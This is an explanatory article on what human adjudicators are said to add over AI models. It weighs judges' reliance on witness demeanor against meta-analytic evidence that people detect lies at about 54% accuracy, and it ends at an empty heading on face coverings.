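# What human adjudicators add that AI models lack, tested against the evidence on lie detection

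## What are human adjudicators said to add?

An adjudicator decides disputes and claims about people's rights. Adjudicators are usually judges, jurors, arbitrators or officials such as asylum officers, but a computer system can also be one. AI models can now read a case file, apply legal rules to it and draft a reasoned decision, so judges and legal scholars have had to explain what a human adds. One old answer is that a person can tell whether witnesses are honest by watching them, though psychologists have tested this ability for decades and mostly found that people have little of it. Other answers concern the questions a human asks, the facts a human notices outside the file, the leniency a human can show, and the legitimacy a human decision has with the people it binds.

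John Roberts, the Chief Justice of the United States, gave a well-known version of the old answer in his year-end report on the federal judiciary, published on 31 December 2023 and devoted to AI. His example was criminal sentencing, where a defendant may address the court before the judge passes sentence (lawyers call this allocution) and the judge has to gauge whether the defendant is sincere. Butterick's *Roberts on AI and the judiciary* quotes and annotates the passage, in which Roberts wrote that "much can turn on a shaking hand, a quivering voice", a bead of sweat or a brief break in eye contact. Roberts added that most people still trust humans more than machines to notice and correctly interpret such clues.

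Roberts made two claims there. He stated outright that people trust humans to read these signs, which a survey can settle. He also implied that humans can read them, by writing that judges "measure the sincerity" of what a defendant says. Only comparing human readings with the truth can settle that second claim.

If human judges add only public trust, the case for them weakens as people get used to machines. But if humans can read sincerity and machines cannot, there is reason to keep a human in the courtroom whatever the public thinks. Sincerity is also hard to test. A recording may later prove that a witness lied about where she was, but no recording will show whether a defendant was sorry, so a judge who misreads remorse will rarely find out.

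### Demeanor, credibility and the honest mistake

Demeanor is how a person looks, sounds and behaves while speaking, as distinct from what they say. Lord Leggatt, an English judge, defined it similarly in a 2018 Court of Appeal judgment reproduced on the legal blog Suesspicious Minds. A written transcript records what a witness says but loses nearly all of the demeanor. Credibility is how believable a witness or statement seems to the person judging it, regardless of whether the witness is telling the truth.

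An honest witness may also be wrong. Lord Pearce explained how in his dissent in *Onassis and Calogeropoulos v Vergottis* (1968), which lawyers still cite, as in 33 Bedford Row's *The Importance of Contemporary Documents*. A truthful witness may have misunderstood a conversation at the time or misremembered it since. Wishful thinking, unconscious bias or too much discussion with others may have changed the memory without the witness noticing. Pearce observed that demeanor mostly concerns whether witnesses appear to be telling the truth as they now believe it. An adjudicator who could judge sincerity perfectly from demeanor would therefore still miss an honest mistake.

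In the Canadian case *Faryna v Chorny* (1952), the court described the opposite error, in which a witness's manner may make a very bad impression on the trial judge even though the surrounding circumstances show decisively that the witness is telling the truth.

### How deep the belief runs

Judges have long treated the face as evidence. Leggatt (2022), in *Would you believe it?*, recounts the 1615 trial of Ann Turner as an accessory to murder. When Turner objected to uncovering her face in court, Sir Edward Coke answered that "the countenance is often an index to the mind". In 2013, a London judge refused to let a defendant testify in a niqab, a veil that leaves only the eyes visible, because he thought it crucial that the jury see her face. In an electronic poll of about 200 people in Leggatt's audience at a legal conference, 85% believed a witness's demeanor may offer important information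 about honesty.

Slaw's *Using Artificial Intelligence for Demeanour Evidence* collects several rulings in which Canadian judges have made the belief part of legal doctrine. When the Supreme Court of Canada kept polygraph evidence out of court in 1987, Justice McIntyre called it a basic tenet of the legal system that judges and juries can assess credibility, and saw no need for expert evidence on the point. In *R. v. N.S.* (2012), a complainant in a sexual assault case wanted to testify in a niqab. Chief Justice McLachlin acknowledged that the court had no expert evidence on whether seeing a face helps anyone judge credibility. She still found a strong link between seeing the face and a fair trial, one "too deeply rooted in our criminal justice system to be set aside" without compelling evidence against it, which puts the burden of proof on those who doubt the link. Leggatt replies that the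 proposition is an empirical claim, which precedent cannot establish.

Many judges doubt that demeanor is a reliable guide to whether evidence is accurate, and the Ontario Court of Appeal has called it notoriously unreliable on its own. But these judges still treat it as relevant, and the rules of appeal give it considerable weight.

### Why appeal courts defer to the judge who saw the witness

An appeal court normally works from the transcript, the exhibits and the trial judge's reasons, without having seen anyone testify. In *Clarke v Edinburgh and District Tramways Co* (1919), Lord Shaw said each appeal judge should ask whether, without the trial judge's advantages, "sometimes broad and sometimes subtle", he could still clearly conclude that the trial judge was "plainly wrong". Shaw counted among those advantages the impression that a witness's hesitations, expressions and even "the turns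 of an eyelid" leave on the person watching, which a transcript cannot reproduce.

Lord Sumner went further in a shipping case, *SS Hontestroom v SS Sagaporack* (1927). He said that not having seen the witnesses leaves appeal judges in a "permanent position of disadvantage", which they are obliged to take into account. Where the trial judge's "estimate of the man" forms a substantial part of the reasons, the appeal court should leave the findings of fact alone unless the trial judge plainly misused the advantage of seeing the witnesses. This applies even if the appeal judges would have weighed the probabilities differently. So a finding based on "I believed her" is harder to overturn than one reasoned from the documents. The UK Supreme Court kept the standard strict in *Henderson v Foxworth Investments Ltd and another* (2014), explaining that, where the trial judge has made no other identifiable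 error, a finding is "plainly wrong" only if no one could reasonably explain or justify it.

Leggatt describes demeanor as historically the main reason judges gave for this deference, but Reed (2013), in *McGraddie v McGraddie and another*, collected others from American and Canadian decisions. Trial judges find facts regularly and get better at it with practice. A second round of fact-finding would cost a great deal, add little accuracy, and make the parties win the same argument twice. The trial judge has also spent days or months on the whole case, while the appeal court sees only the parts in dispute. None of these reasons depends on demeanor, so appeal courts would still have grounds to defer if demeanor turned out to be worthless as a guide to honesty. But Sumner's special protection for findings about "the man" would then be hard to defend.

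*McGraddie* shows how hard it can be to separate demeanor from content. A father gave his son a cheque for £285,000. The father said the money was to buy him a house; the son and the son's partner said it was a gift. The trial judge believed the father, in part because his answers had an energy and "an air of conviction", while the son seemed casual, even about his mother's terminal illness. But the judge also noted that the son had contradicted himself over an earlier house purchase, and that the partner had changed her story when counsel showed her documents. Three appeal judges reversed him on eight points from the record. Reed, for a unanimous Supreme Court, found that only four had any substance and that the trial judge had expressly taken each of them into account. After the son testified, his own lawyer tried to amend the case to plead that he had an autistic spectrum disorder, which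 would have explained his manner without suggesting that he was lying. The grandson's testimony illustrates Pearce's distinction, because the trial judge thought him honest but not necessarily reliable, since he was largely repeating what his parents had told him.

### Orozco v. County of Monterey

In *Jacob Orozco vs. County of Monterey*, decided on 2 March 2026, California's Workers' Compensation Appeals Board extended the reasoning for deferring to a judge who saw the witnesses, and set aside the decision of a judge who had not. Orozco claimed that he had injured his left ankle at work in October 2022. He filed in April 2024, and the county argued that he was too late. Nobody testified at the trial in November 2025. Instead, the lawyers made "offers of proof", statements of what a witness would say if called. Each side made one about Orozco's testimony, and a third covered a witness for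 the county. Neither side objected to the other's. The judge accepted all three, found the claim timely and ruled for Orozco. The county then asked the Board to reconsider.

Three commissioners rescinded the award and sent the case back. They held that the offers of proof were not substantial evidence on so crucial an issue, because the judge "did not have the opportunity to view the witnesses' demeanor and presentation" and so could not assess credibility from observation. They cited an earlier California case for this, but no research. In laboratory studies, people who judge honesty from demeanor are right about 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In an earlier case, reported in HRD's *California Workers' Comp Board sides with state employee*, the same Board gave great weight to the findings of a judge who had watched the witnesses.

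The result in *Orozco* may well be right for a different reason, because a lawyer's summary leaves the other side nobody to cross-examine, and a live witness can give answers that neither lawyer expected. The commissioners, however, based their decision on the importance of watching witnesses, not of questioning them. Their reasoning protects the live hearing. It would rule out an AI model that decided from written summaries, but they used it to reverse a human judge who had done the same.

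### What else a human is said to contribute

Questioning is the contribution most closely related to demeanor, because a witness's manner may suggest which answers a judge or cross-examiner should follow up. Slaw quotes a New Zealand judge on the look that means "I hoped not to be asked that question". Such a look proves nothing, but it may prompt another question, and the answer can be checked against other evidence. Someone who is poor at spotting lies could still be good at this kind of questioning.

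Human decision-makers may also observe facts relevant to the outcome that an algorithm's data do not contain, which researchers call private information. The Supreme Court of Canada made a similar point in *R v Belnavis* when it said that trial judges who hear witnesses learn a great deal that even a complete transcript does not show. This information need not concern lying. For example, a judge may see that a defendant is ill or has not understood the question. Such observations can also mislead, as in *McGraddie*, where the son's presentation at times suggested to the trial judge that medication had impaired him, although there was no reason to believe he was taking any.

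Roberts's other main theme is discretion. He compared judging with tennis, where cameras have replaced line judges at many tournaments. A serve is in or out, he wrote, with no room for discretion, whereas legal decisions often involve "gray areas" that call for human judgment. Appeal judges decide whether a lower court has abused its discretion and how the law should develop in new fields. In Roberts's view, AI draws largely on existing information and can inform such decisions but not make them. Butterick agrees that models depend on past information, and imagines all of them being out of date on the day Congress legalizes marijuana. That example is weaker now, because a current model can read a new statute included in its prompt. A stronger version of the argument concerns formalism, which means deciding strictly by rules and precedent without regard to sympathy or wider fairness. A model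 may have the new law and still apply it where a humane judge would hold back.

People may also value a human decision for its own sake. Roberts cited studies of a "human-AI fairness gap", the amount by which people rate a procedure as less fair when a machine decides instead of a human. A judge is also accountable, as an identifiable person who must give reasons and whom a higher court can correct. This is hard to reconcile with the claim about demeanor, because the more a decision depends on an impression, the harder it is to hold the decision-maker accountable for it. In one Ontario case, the Court of Appeal ordered a new hearing because a disciplinary panel had found a complainant "forthright" without explaining why, which made the finding impossible to review.

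The last contribution arises only where a machine already takes part. A human reviewer is supposed to notice when the model's recommendation is wrong and override it. Butterick raises the worry of automation bias, people's tendency to give a result extra weight because a machine produced it.

### Vos's five reasons

A recent list from a senior judge leaves demeanor out altogether. Sir Geoffrey Vos is Master of the Rolls, the head of civil justice in England and Wales. Vos (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Judiciary*, a lecture he gave in Edinburgh on 30 April, offered five reasons why humans will remain important to justice:

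- Human judges will still be needed for final appeals about a person's basic legal rights.
- Humans will have to develop legal principles as culture and society change.
- Machines decide quickly, but people take time to understand and accept a decision, and other people must help them do it.
- Justice depends as much on the confidence people have in the system as on the precise outcomes.
- Modern life is complicated, and people will want lawyers to explain it.

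Most of the list concerns how people receive a decision rather than how accurate it is. Vos expects machines to decide many routine cases as reliably as human judges, but he thinks people should give up a human judge only by informed consent.

Two weeks earlier, in *Lawyers and Legal Education in the Machine Age*, Vos (2026) had himself raised a difficulty for his argument from confidence. He recalled the irritable judges of the past, whose erratic decisions probably drew no more appeals than those of steadier judges do today. People will sometimes accept a worse decision as readily as a better one, so their trust is useful to a court system but is not evidence of skill. That trust may not last, since Vos said in Edinburgh that younger people do not share their elders' hostility to the idea of a machine deciding.

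### Three tests

A claimed human ability can justify requiring a human adjudicator only if humans measurably have it, current AI models lack it, and the procedure lets the adjudicator use it.

Long judicial experience does not show whether judges can detect lies, because a trial judge rarely learns afterward which witnesses lied. Testing the claim about legitimacy requires measuring whether people value a human decision, and whether they would still value it if the machine were more accurate. Human adjudicators have to be compared with current models, and the result can differ for each contribution. For example, a model might question a witness well but have no information about how the defendant looked in the dock.

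Procedure is the easiest of the three to overlook. In *Orozco* the law provided a human judge, but the parties called no witnesses, so the judge had no chance to use any skill at reading people. Appeal judges, whom Vos puts at the top of his list, never see the witnesses either, so the case for keeping them human has to rest on something other than demeanor.

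## How accurately do people detect lies from demeanor?

To measure how accurately people detect lies, researchers must know independently whether each speaker lied. Psychologists call this knowledge ground truth. Courts seldom have it, so psychologists create it in experiments. They record volunteers whom they have asked either to lie or to tell the truth, perhaps about their opinions or an event they have just watched. Other volunteers, here called observers, watch the recordings and label each statement a lie or the truth. Usually half the statements are lies, so an observer who guesses will be right about 50% of the time.

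Bond and DePaulo (2006), in *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, pooled the English-language experiments of this kind they could find up to August 2005. They collected 206 documents, about a third of them unpublished, in which 24,483 observers judged statements by 4,435 speakers. In a typical experiment, 41 observers each judged 16 statements, each made by a different stranger and lasting 52 seconds. They left out experiments in which observers knew the speaker, had training or used an aid such as a polygraph.

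Observers were right 54% of the time. They recognized 61% of the truths but only 47% of the lies, slightly fewer than the 50% expected from random guessing. Results varied little across the 292 groups of observers. The best group averaged 73% and the worst 31%, but fewer than one in seven scored above 60%. The extreme scores came mostly from small experiments, as one would expect if they were due to chance. One of the largest experiments, with more than 10,000 judgments, averaged 54.3%.

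Bond and DePaulo were reluctant to call this ability negligible. They estimated that observers saw truths as more honest than lies by about 0.4 standard deviations, a larger effect than about 60% of those social psychologists study. The gap is too consistent to be due to chance, so people do have some ability. But four more correct answers per hundred than chance is a very small improvement for an adjudicator, who has to decide about one witness at a time.

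### Picture, sound and transcript

Even 54% flatters demeanor, because most of these observers could also hear what the speaker said. Bond and DePaulo separated the results by what observers saw and heard:

| What observers had | Correct judgments | Statements judged true |
|---|---|---|
| Picture only | 50.5% | 52.2% |
| Sound only | 53.0% | 58.8% |
| Picture and sound | 54.0% | 56.3% |

Observers who watched video without sound did barely better than guessing. In the fifty studies that compared channels directly, they did worse than people who had sound, with or without a picture. They also did worse than people who read a transcript, though only ten comparisons between picture and transcript were available. Accuracy did not differ significantly among people who read, listened, or watched with sound.

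These experiments provide no evidence that people who read a transcript are worse at telling lies from truths, so they don't support Lord Sumner's view that appeal judges are at a disadvantage because they haven't seen the witnesses. Appeal judges may still be at a disadvantage in other ways.

An influential theory from 1969 held that liars control their faces better than their hands and feet, so an observer should watch the body. Bond and DePaulo found that observers did about equally poorly whether they saw only the face or only the body, although just nine groups had judged the body alone.

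### Experience and familiarity

People whose work exposes them to lies were about as accurate as other people at detecting them. Most observers in these experiments were students, but 2,842 were experts such as police officers, judges, psychiatrists, customs officials and auditors. In 20 comparisons where experts and other people judged the same statements, the experts did very slightly worse, by a margin that chance could easily produce. Across all the experiments, experts scored 54.5% and everyone else scored 53.3%, but most of that gap disappeared once Bond and DePaulo adjusted for other differences between the studies. The experts were also more suspicious, judging 52% of statements true, compared with 56% for everyone else.

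Observers were slightly more accurate when they had already seen the speaker (55.9%, compared with 52.3% for those who had not) and when the speaker had no time to prepare. A trial judge usually watches a witness for much longer than 52 seconds, which should help, but witnesses often know well in advance what they will have to explain.

In controlled comparisons, people who talked with the speaker were not significantly better at spotting lies than people who only watched the conversation. They were more trusting, however, and judged 65% of statements true across the experiments, compared with about 56% for those who only watched.

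Observers who could see but not hear the speakers judged 54% of unmotivated speakers truthful, but only 47% of those motivated to be believed. Bond and DePaulo's explanation is that people expect a liar to look tormented, and a truthful person who fears disbelief can look tormented too. They found that motivation made lies slightly easier to catch in experiments that varied it directly, but not in comparisons across experiments. Stakes are usually higher in court than in the laboratory, so the results may differ there.

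### Truth bias and the base rate

Truth bias is the tendency to judge statements true more often than the evidence warrants. Observers in these experiments believed about 56% of statements, although usually only half were true, so they judged truths more accurately than lies.

Bond and DePaulo found that groups who caught more lies also tended to disbelieve more truths, and that the share of statements a group believed was unrelated to its accuracy. Telling people to be more skeptical would therefore mostly replace one kind of mistake, believing lies, with another, disbelieving truths.

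Timothy Levine, a communication researcher at the University of Oklahoma, explains the bias with truth-default theory. According to his *Deception and Deception Detection*, people presume honesty unless something makes them doubt it, and this usually serves them well because most communication is honest. An experimenter who asks "Was that a lie?" has already raised the doubt. *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy* (Levine, 2021) argues that without such a prompt, people catch almost no lies in real time. Court hearings also prompt doubt, since the parties are usually there because they disagree.

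Because observers do better on truths, their overall accuracy depends on the base rate, the share of statements that are deceptive. Levine and Hee Sun Park expressed this as a formula:

accuracy = (share of truths × accuracy on truths) + (share of lies × accuracy on lies)

With equal numbers of lies and truths, the formula predicts accuracy of 0.5 × 61% + 0.5 × 47% = 54%. If nine statements in ten are true, it predicts about 60%, and if nine in ten are lies, about 48%. *The Effects of Truth–Lie Base Rate on Interactive Deception Detection Accuracy* (Levine, Clare and colleagues, 2014) reports three experiments with 568 people that tested this prediction. Accuracy rose in a straight line with the share of truths, both for people who took part in the conversation and for those who only watched.

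*A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) reanalyzes Bond and DePaulo's data in terms of truth-default theory. It also considers what follows from having people judge equal numbers of lies and truths, as 343 of the 384 groups in the data did. So 54% is a fair summary of the laboratory results, but it cannot serve as an estimate for a courtroom, where the share of lying witnesses is unknown and probably not half.

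People can score higher where most witnesses are honest without being better at detecting lies. If nine in ten witnesses tell the truth, observers with the laboratory's error rates would be right about 60% of the time. Someone who believed every witness would be right 90% of the time but would never catch a liar.

### How much a verdict of "lying" is worth

If an adjudicator who reads demeanor as well as the average observer concludes that a witness is lying, how much weight should that conclusion carry?

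Observers correctly identified 47% of lies and 61% of truths, which means they mistook 39% of truths for lies. They were therefore about 1.2 times (0.47/0.39) as likely to judge a statement a lie when it was one as when it was true.

If half of 1,000 witnesses are lying, the adjudicator will call 235 of the 500 liars liars, along with 195 of the 500 truthful witnesses. Of the 430 people the adjudicator disbelieves, 235 are lying, so a "lie" verdict raises the probability that a witness is lying from 50% to 55%. In the experiments with equal numbers of lies and truths, Bond and DePaulo found that 56% of "lie" verdicts were correct.

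If only 200 of the 1,000 witnesses are lying, the adjudicator will disbelieve 94 of them and also 312 of the 800 who are telling the truth. The adjudicator's verdict is therefore weak evidence either way. Of the witnesses the adjudicator disbelieves, 23% (94 of 406) are lying, and of those the adjudicator believes, 18% are, compared with 20% of all the witnesses.

By contrast, suppose a bank record is ten times as likely to exist if the witness is lying as if the witness is telling the truth. Finding the record would raise the probability that the witness is lying from 20% to 71%.

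The example assumes that the adjudicator is as trusting as the average observer, and that the impression adds something to the other evidence instead of repeating it. It also uses results from observers who mostly heard the words. The same arithmetic with the averages for observers who saw only the picture gives a ratio of about 1.02, which would leave a 20% suspicion at 20%.

### Observers barely differ, but speakers do

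Although average accuracy is 54%, a few people might be unusually good at detecting lies. If so, a court system could look for them and appoint them. *It's the deceiver, not the receiver* summarizes a second meta-analysis, from 2008, in which Bond and DePaulo examined this possibility using 247 samples, with 12,704 observers and 6,060 speakers.

Someone skilled at detecting lies should do well across different sets of statements, but observers showed hardly any such consistency. Their scores had a reliability of 0.13, where 1 is perfect. People who were good at recognizing truths were not reliably good at recognizing lies. After correcting for measurement error, Bond and DePaulo estimated that ability varied by less than one percentage point around the average. The best scores were no better than luck would produce in a group that large.

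Observers differed more in how trusting they were than in how accurately they detected lies. Some speakers seemed credible whether or not they were lying, and the speaker's credibility affected the verdict more than any other difference between individuals.

Some people may still have a little skill at detecting lies. In *Good Liars Are Neither 'Dark' Nor Self-Deceptive*, 75 people both told lies and judged other people's. Those who were better at spotting lies were also harder to catch (a correlation of 0.47 in size), and an earlier experiment found the same pattern. Luck alone should not produce such a link. But the group as a whole could hardly tell lies from truths, and courts do not test judges for this skill.

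Levine suggests that observers beat chance because a few people are terrible liars. Suppose one liar in eight gives the lie away completely, and observers believe 61% of all other speakers, whether or not they are telling the truth. Observers would then recognize 61% of truths and 47% of lies, which matches the averages in the experiments. If this is right, watching a witness helps with a few transparent liars and is close to useless with everyone else.

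### When demeanor contradicts the truth

In 2011 Levine and seven colleagues published a direct test of how much a speaker's manner matters. They used recordings of volunteers who had played a trivia game for money, been given a chance to cheat, and then been interviewed about whether they had cheated. Some speakers looked honest and others did not, and the researchers knew which had lied.

They then showed observers two sets of speakers. In the matched set, the truthful speakers looked honest and the liars looked dishonest. In the mismatched set, the truthful speakers looked dishonest and the liars looked honest. Observers did well on the matched speakers and worse than chance on the mismatched ones. Across five experiments, the choice of speakers explained as much as 98% of the variation in accuracy.

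Levine showed such recordings to law enforcement agents with at least 15 years of interrogation experience, as the journalist Malcolm Gladwell describes in *Talking to Strangers* (2019). The agents were right about every matched speaker, whereas ordinary observers are right about 70% to 75% of the time. On mismatched speakers the agents were right only 20% of the time, and on liars who seemed sincere, 14%.

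The agents read demeanor more consistently than amateurs did, evidently because of what they had learned in their work. This made them better at judging speakers whose demeanor matched their honesty, and much worse at judging speakers whose demeanor was misleading. Levine chose the speakers deliberately, so the result doesn't imply that experienced agents are wrong about 80% of the people they meet. But it does show that professionals can all reach the same wrong judgment for reasons they consider good.

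A professional in that position may also feel sure of their judgment. *Content, context, cues, and demeanor in deception detection* (Levine, 2022) cites research showing that people generally overestimate their ability to detect lies. An appeal court that defers to a trial judge's firm impression of a witness cannot tell whether the witness's demeanor matched their honesty.

In Levine's account, 11 behaviors and impressions combine to make a person seem honest, but the combination has little to do with whether the person is honest. *Why Do Lie-Catchers Fail?* (Hartwig and Bond, 2011) found that people tend to believe speakers who have pleasant faces, are baby-faced, or seem cooperative and involved, and to disbelieve speakers who seem incompetent. A nervous, inarticulate witness may lose credibility for reasons unrelated to the truth, much as the court in *Faryna v Chorny* warned.

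### The cues people believe in

A cue is an observable feature of behavior or speech that is thought to distinguish lies from truths. Hartwig and Bond describe a survey in which researchers asked people in 58 countries how they can tell when someone is lying. In 51 of the countries, the cue people named most often was looking away.

Liars' behavior differs little from that of people telling the truth. In 2003, DePaulo and colleagues reviewed 120 samples of speakers, in which researchers had measured 158 possible cues to lying. *I Told You So!* (2026) notes that nearly 75% of the cues had no relation to lying, and most of the others had only a weak one. *Scientific Evidence and Cue Theories in Deception Research* (Levine, 2018) lists the cues that researchers had studied most often, some of which appear below. The last column gives the difference between the average liar and the average truth-teller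 in standard deviations (d). A plus sign means that liars showed more of the behavior.

| Cue | Number of studies | Difference (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Details in the account | 24 | −0.30 |
| Tension in the voice | 10 | +0.26 |
| Pitch of the voice | 21 | +0.21 |
| Fidgeting | 14 | +0.16 |
| Shifts in posture | 29 | +0.05 |
| Eye contact | 32 | +0.01 |
| Smiling | 27 | 0.00 |
| Hand movements | 29 | 0.00 |

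Two of the signs Chief Justice Roberts mentioned, a quivering voice and a break in eye contact, correspond roughly to cues in this table. The quivering voice has some support as a sign of lying and the break in eye contact has none, though Roberts was writing about remorse, not factual lies.

Even the cues that work are hard to use on one person. A difference of 0.21 in pitch means that if you picked a liar and a truth-teller at random, the liar would have the higher voice about 56% of the time (assuming pitch follows a bell curve in both groups). The listener would also have to know how high the witness's voice normally is. The largest difference in the table is in how much detail a speaker gives, and a transcript preserves that because it is part of what the witness says.

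Levine points out that the measured differences between liars and truth-tellers have also shrunk as evidence has accumulated. A 1981 meta-analysis put the difference in pitch at 2.26, which would have made lies easy to hear. By 2003 the estimate was 0.21. Reviews also disagree about other cues. Hand movements showed no difference in the 2003 review, which drew on 951 people, but a difference of 0.38 in a later review that drew on only 308. Levine argues that so many things besides lying affect behaviors like fidgeting and gaze that a cue that works in one experiment often fails in the next.

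### Wrong cues or weak cues?

People's accuracy may be only 54% because they look for the wrong things, such as averted eyes, in which case training could fix the problem. Or liars and truth-tellers may behave so similarly that there is little to find. Hartwig and Bond tested these explanations against each other in 2011.

People judge whether someone is lying mostly from a general impression of that person, even when they say they watch the eyes. Eye contact was only weakly related to whether observers judged someone to be lying (a correlation of −0.15, on a scale where 0 is no relation and 1 or −1 is a perfect one). Seeming incompetent was much more strongly related, at 0.59.

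Hartwig and Bond compared 57 cues that researchers had studied both as signs of lying and as influences on observers. In general, the better a cue was at indicating a lie, the more observers relied on it (a correlation of 0.59). They found no cue that observers reliably interpreted in the wrong direction. But observers gave the cues too much weight. The average cue had a correlation of 0.25 with their verdicts but only 0.09 with actual lying.

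To divide the blame, Hartwig and Bond used the lens model, a method that the psychologist Egon Brunswik devised for studying judgments made from uncertain signs. It treats accuracy as the product of three numbers:

- how well the cues, taken together, predict whether a speaker is lying (0.36);
- how well the same cues predict what observers will conclude (0.63);
- how closely the two sets of predictions agree (0.93).

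Multiplying the three numbers gives 0.21, the usual correlation between observers' verdicts and the truth. The third number would be low if observers relied on the wrong cues, but it is already close to its maximum of 1. Training that raised it to 1 would increase accuracy only from 0.21 to 0.23. The weakness is in the first number, which measures how well the cues predict lying. In studies of other kinds of judgment, the cues predict the right answer with an average correlation of 0.80. If cues to lying were that good, the same observers would reach 0.47 without any training.

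This calculation assumes that the mistakes in the two sets of predictions are unrelated. Hartwig and Bond estimated that a more realistic assumption would lower the third number to between 0.73 and 0.86. Training could then help more, but the weakness of the cues would still account for most of the problem. They concluded that it would be better to make liars and truth-tellers behave more differently from each other, which an interviewer may be able to do by asking the right questions.

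### What a formula can do with the same cues

*Lie Detection from Multiple Cues* (Hartwig and Bond, 2014) provides the best evidence that behavior contains more information than observers get from it. It covers 144 samples in which researchers had combined several cues statistically. In such a study, researchers score each statement on cues such as detail, pitch and fidgeting. They already know which statements are lies, so they can calculate how much weight to give each cue in an equation that separates the lies from the truths.

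The equations' predictions had an average correlation of 0.52 with actual lying. That figure is too high, because an equation fitted to known answers also fits chance patterns in the data. Hartwig and Bond estimated that on new statements the correlation would fall to 0.42 and the equations would classify about 68% of the statements correctly.

That is far better than 54%, and the result also held under conditions closer to real investigations. In 16 of the samples, the liars had strong reasons to succeed, and most of them were covering up crimes. Their lies were about as easy to detect as those of volunteers with nothing at stake. The 2011 conclusion therefore needs some qualification. Human observers perform poorly partly because the cues are weak, but also because they don't use all the information the cues provide.

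It is less clear how much of this evidence supports relying on demeanor. On average, nearly half the cues in a study came from the content of speech and another 14% from writing. Only about 20% were visible, and 11% came from the voice. But equations that relied more on visible cues did not do significantly worse than the rest. A judge might therefore see useful information but be unable to turn it into an accurate verdict.

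Nothing in these studies suggests that a person could do what the equations did. Hartwig and Bond caution that the method works only where researchers have a large number of lies and truths told in similar situations and already know which are which. A trial judge has one witness, no list of correct answers and no way to score a dozen behaviors while following the testimony. An equation from one setting also might not work in another. The 68% is a calculated estimate for new statements, and Levine's evidence that cues appear in some experiments but not others gives reason to doubt that it would hold if the setting changed from, say, a mock theft to a contract dispute.

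Even if an adjudicator matched the equations' 68% accuracy, and that accuracy applied equally to lies and truths, most of the witnesses they disbelieved could be telling the truth. If each witness initially had a 20% chance of lying, a judgment that a witness was lying would raise that chance to about 35%, so roughly two in three disbelieved witnesses would be truthful.

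## Do the laboratory findings hold in real hearings?

Trials differ from experiments in ways that could make lies easier to catch. A witness has more to lose than a volunteer and testifies for longer. Judges have years of practice, and jurors can compare impressions before they decide. In *Detecting deceit during trials*, Denault and Jupe raised a general objection of this kind against four researchers who had called the Canadian Supreme Court's reliance on nonverbal communication unfounded. They argued that these critics had not considered what is distinctive about trials.

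### Higher stakes

In the experiments that Bond and DePaulo reviewed, a speaker's motivation made little difference to accuracy, but the stakes were usually lower than in court.

Nadav Klein and Nicholas Epley of the University of Chicago tested how well people detect lies told for large sums. They used *Golden Balls*, a British television show whose contestants competed for as much as £100,000 and had to judge when their rivals were lying (Quartz, *Research shows how you can tell if someone is lying*). People who watched alone were right 48.7% of the time (Business Standard, 2015), about the rate expected by chance.

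Results from footage of real trials are similar. *LegalEye* (2025), which presents a lie-detection program trained on courtroom video, cites an earlier test in which people judged 121 clips. They scored below 60%, whether they had the full video, only the sound or only the picture. Researchers label such clips as truthful or deceptive based on verdicts or corroborating evidence, so a mistaken verdict can produce a wrong label. These errors probably inflate the observers' scores. If a jury convicted a truthful defendant for looking shifty, an observer who judged the defendant to be lying for the same reason would be marked correct.

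### Longer testimony

A trial judge may watch a witness for days, whereas the typical experimental recording lasts less than a minute. In his 2022 lecture, Leggatt cites research in which longer observation did not improve accuracy. But that research compared laboratory interviews of different lengths, and none of them resembled a week of testimony in court.

Long testimony gives the adjudicator more statements to check against other evidence, whether they are heard live or read in a transcript. Watching the witness also shows the adjudicator how that person normally behaves, which might make a sudden change stand out. The Supreme Court of Canada's *R. v. N.S.* (2012) quotes a New Zealand judge on witnesses who pass from calm speech to "an excited gabble", or start looking at their feet. He thought such changes helped in assessing credibility, despite barriers of culture and language.

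Levine's research gives reason to doubt that inconsistent demeanor over the course of an interview is a sign of lying. Leggatt reports that such inconsistency is one of the 11 behaviors and impressions in Levine's set, which had little to do with actual honesty. A witness may also falter because a question is painful.

### Years of practice

Judges can grow more confident over a career without growing more accurate at judging honesty because, unlike weather forecasters, they rarely find out whether they were right. If a judge rejects an honest witness's testimony, usually nothing happens to reveal the mistake. An appeal seldom helps, because the appeal judges defer to the trial judge's impression and have no independent knowledge of the truth. Perjury prosecutions could correct some errors, but *LegalEye* cites an analysis of 230 court rulings in which perjury rarely came to light.

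Judges would learn slowly even with perfect feedback. Suppose a judge is right 54% of the time and later learns the truth about every witness. The judge would need about 1,200 witnesses to distinguish that record from guessing by the usual statistical standards (a 5% risk of seeing a skill that isn't there and an 80% chance of detecting one that is). Comparing two ways of reading witnesses could take many more. Hartwig and Bond also traced most of people's inaccuracy to weak cues, which practice cannot strengthen.

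The best evidence in favor of experience comes from research on children. Palo Alto University's *(In)Accuracy of Adults’ Deception Detection in Children Equal to Chance* summarizes a 2017 meta-analysis by Jennifer Gongola, Nicholas Scurich and Jodi Quas of 45 experiments in which 7,893 adults judged 1,858 children aged 3 to 15. The adults were right 54% of the time, recognizing 63.8% of truths and 47.5% of lies. This is almost the same as with adult speakers, even though children are less able to control their behavior and so might be expected to be easier to read.

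Professionals such as social workers, police officers and teachers did slightly better than other adults. More confident people were also right slightly more often, though the researchers called the link "meager at best" and advised against relying on it. Many of the experiments used only yes-or-no questions in interviews that lasted seconds, so a skilled interviewer might do better in practice. Still, the professionals' advantage in the experiments is too small to justify much trust in their impressions.

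### Jurors who deliberate together

Klein and Epley also tested whether discussion helps. In their first two experiments, individuals or groups of three watched ten videos and decided whether each speaker was lying. Groups caught more lies than individuals but were no better at recognizing truths. According to Scientific American's *Lie Detection Is a Team Sport*, groups did better only when their members conferred before reaching a conclusion. When judging contestants on *Golden Balls*, groups were right 53.2% of the time, 4.5 percentage points more often than individuals but no more often than the average person in the wider research.

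A jury gains less accuracy from its size than simple probability suggests, because jurors all watch the same witness. If each person were right 54% of the time and everyone's errors were independent, a majority vote would be right 56% of the time with three people and 61% with eleven. But an honest witness who looks evasive will mislead most of the jurors, and adding more jurors does not cancel an error they share. Discussion can help if one juror noticed a contradiction in what the witness said that the others missed, but it can't help in the many hearings where one judge or official decides alone.

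### What experiments cannot settle

Researchers have no good way to measure how often judges are right about the witnesses in their own courtrooms, or about a defendant's remorse, because they have no ground truth to check those judgments against. Laboratory studies also cannot show whether a judge who knows the whole file can make better use of demeanor than a stranger watching a clip.

These gaps weaken the evidence against relying on demeanor but provide no evidence for it. Anyone who dismisses the experiments as unrealistic has only judicial experience to rely on. Meanwhile, courts have to choose a rule, and the result can depend on which side has to prove its case.

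### Face coverings as a test case

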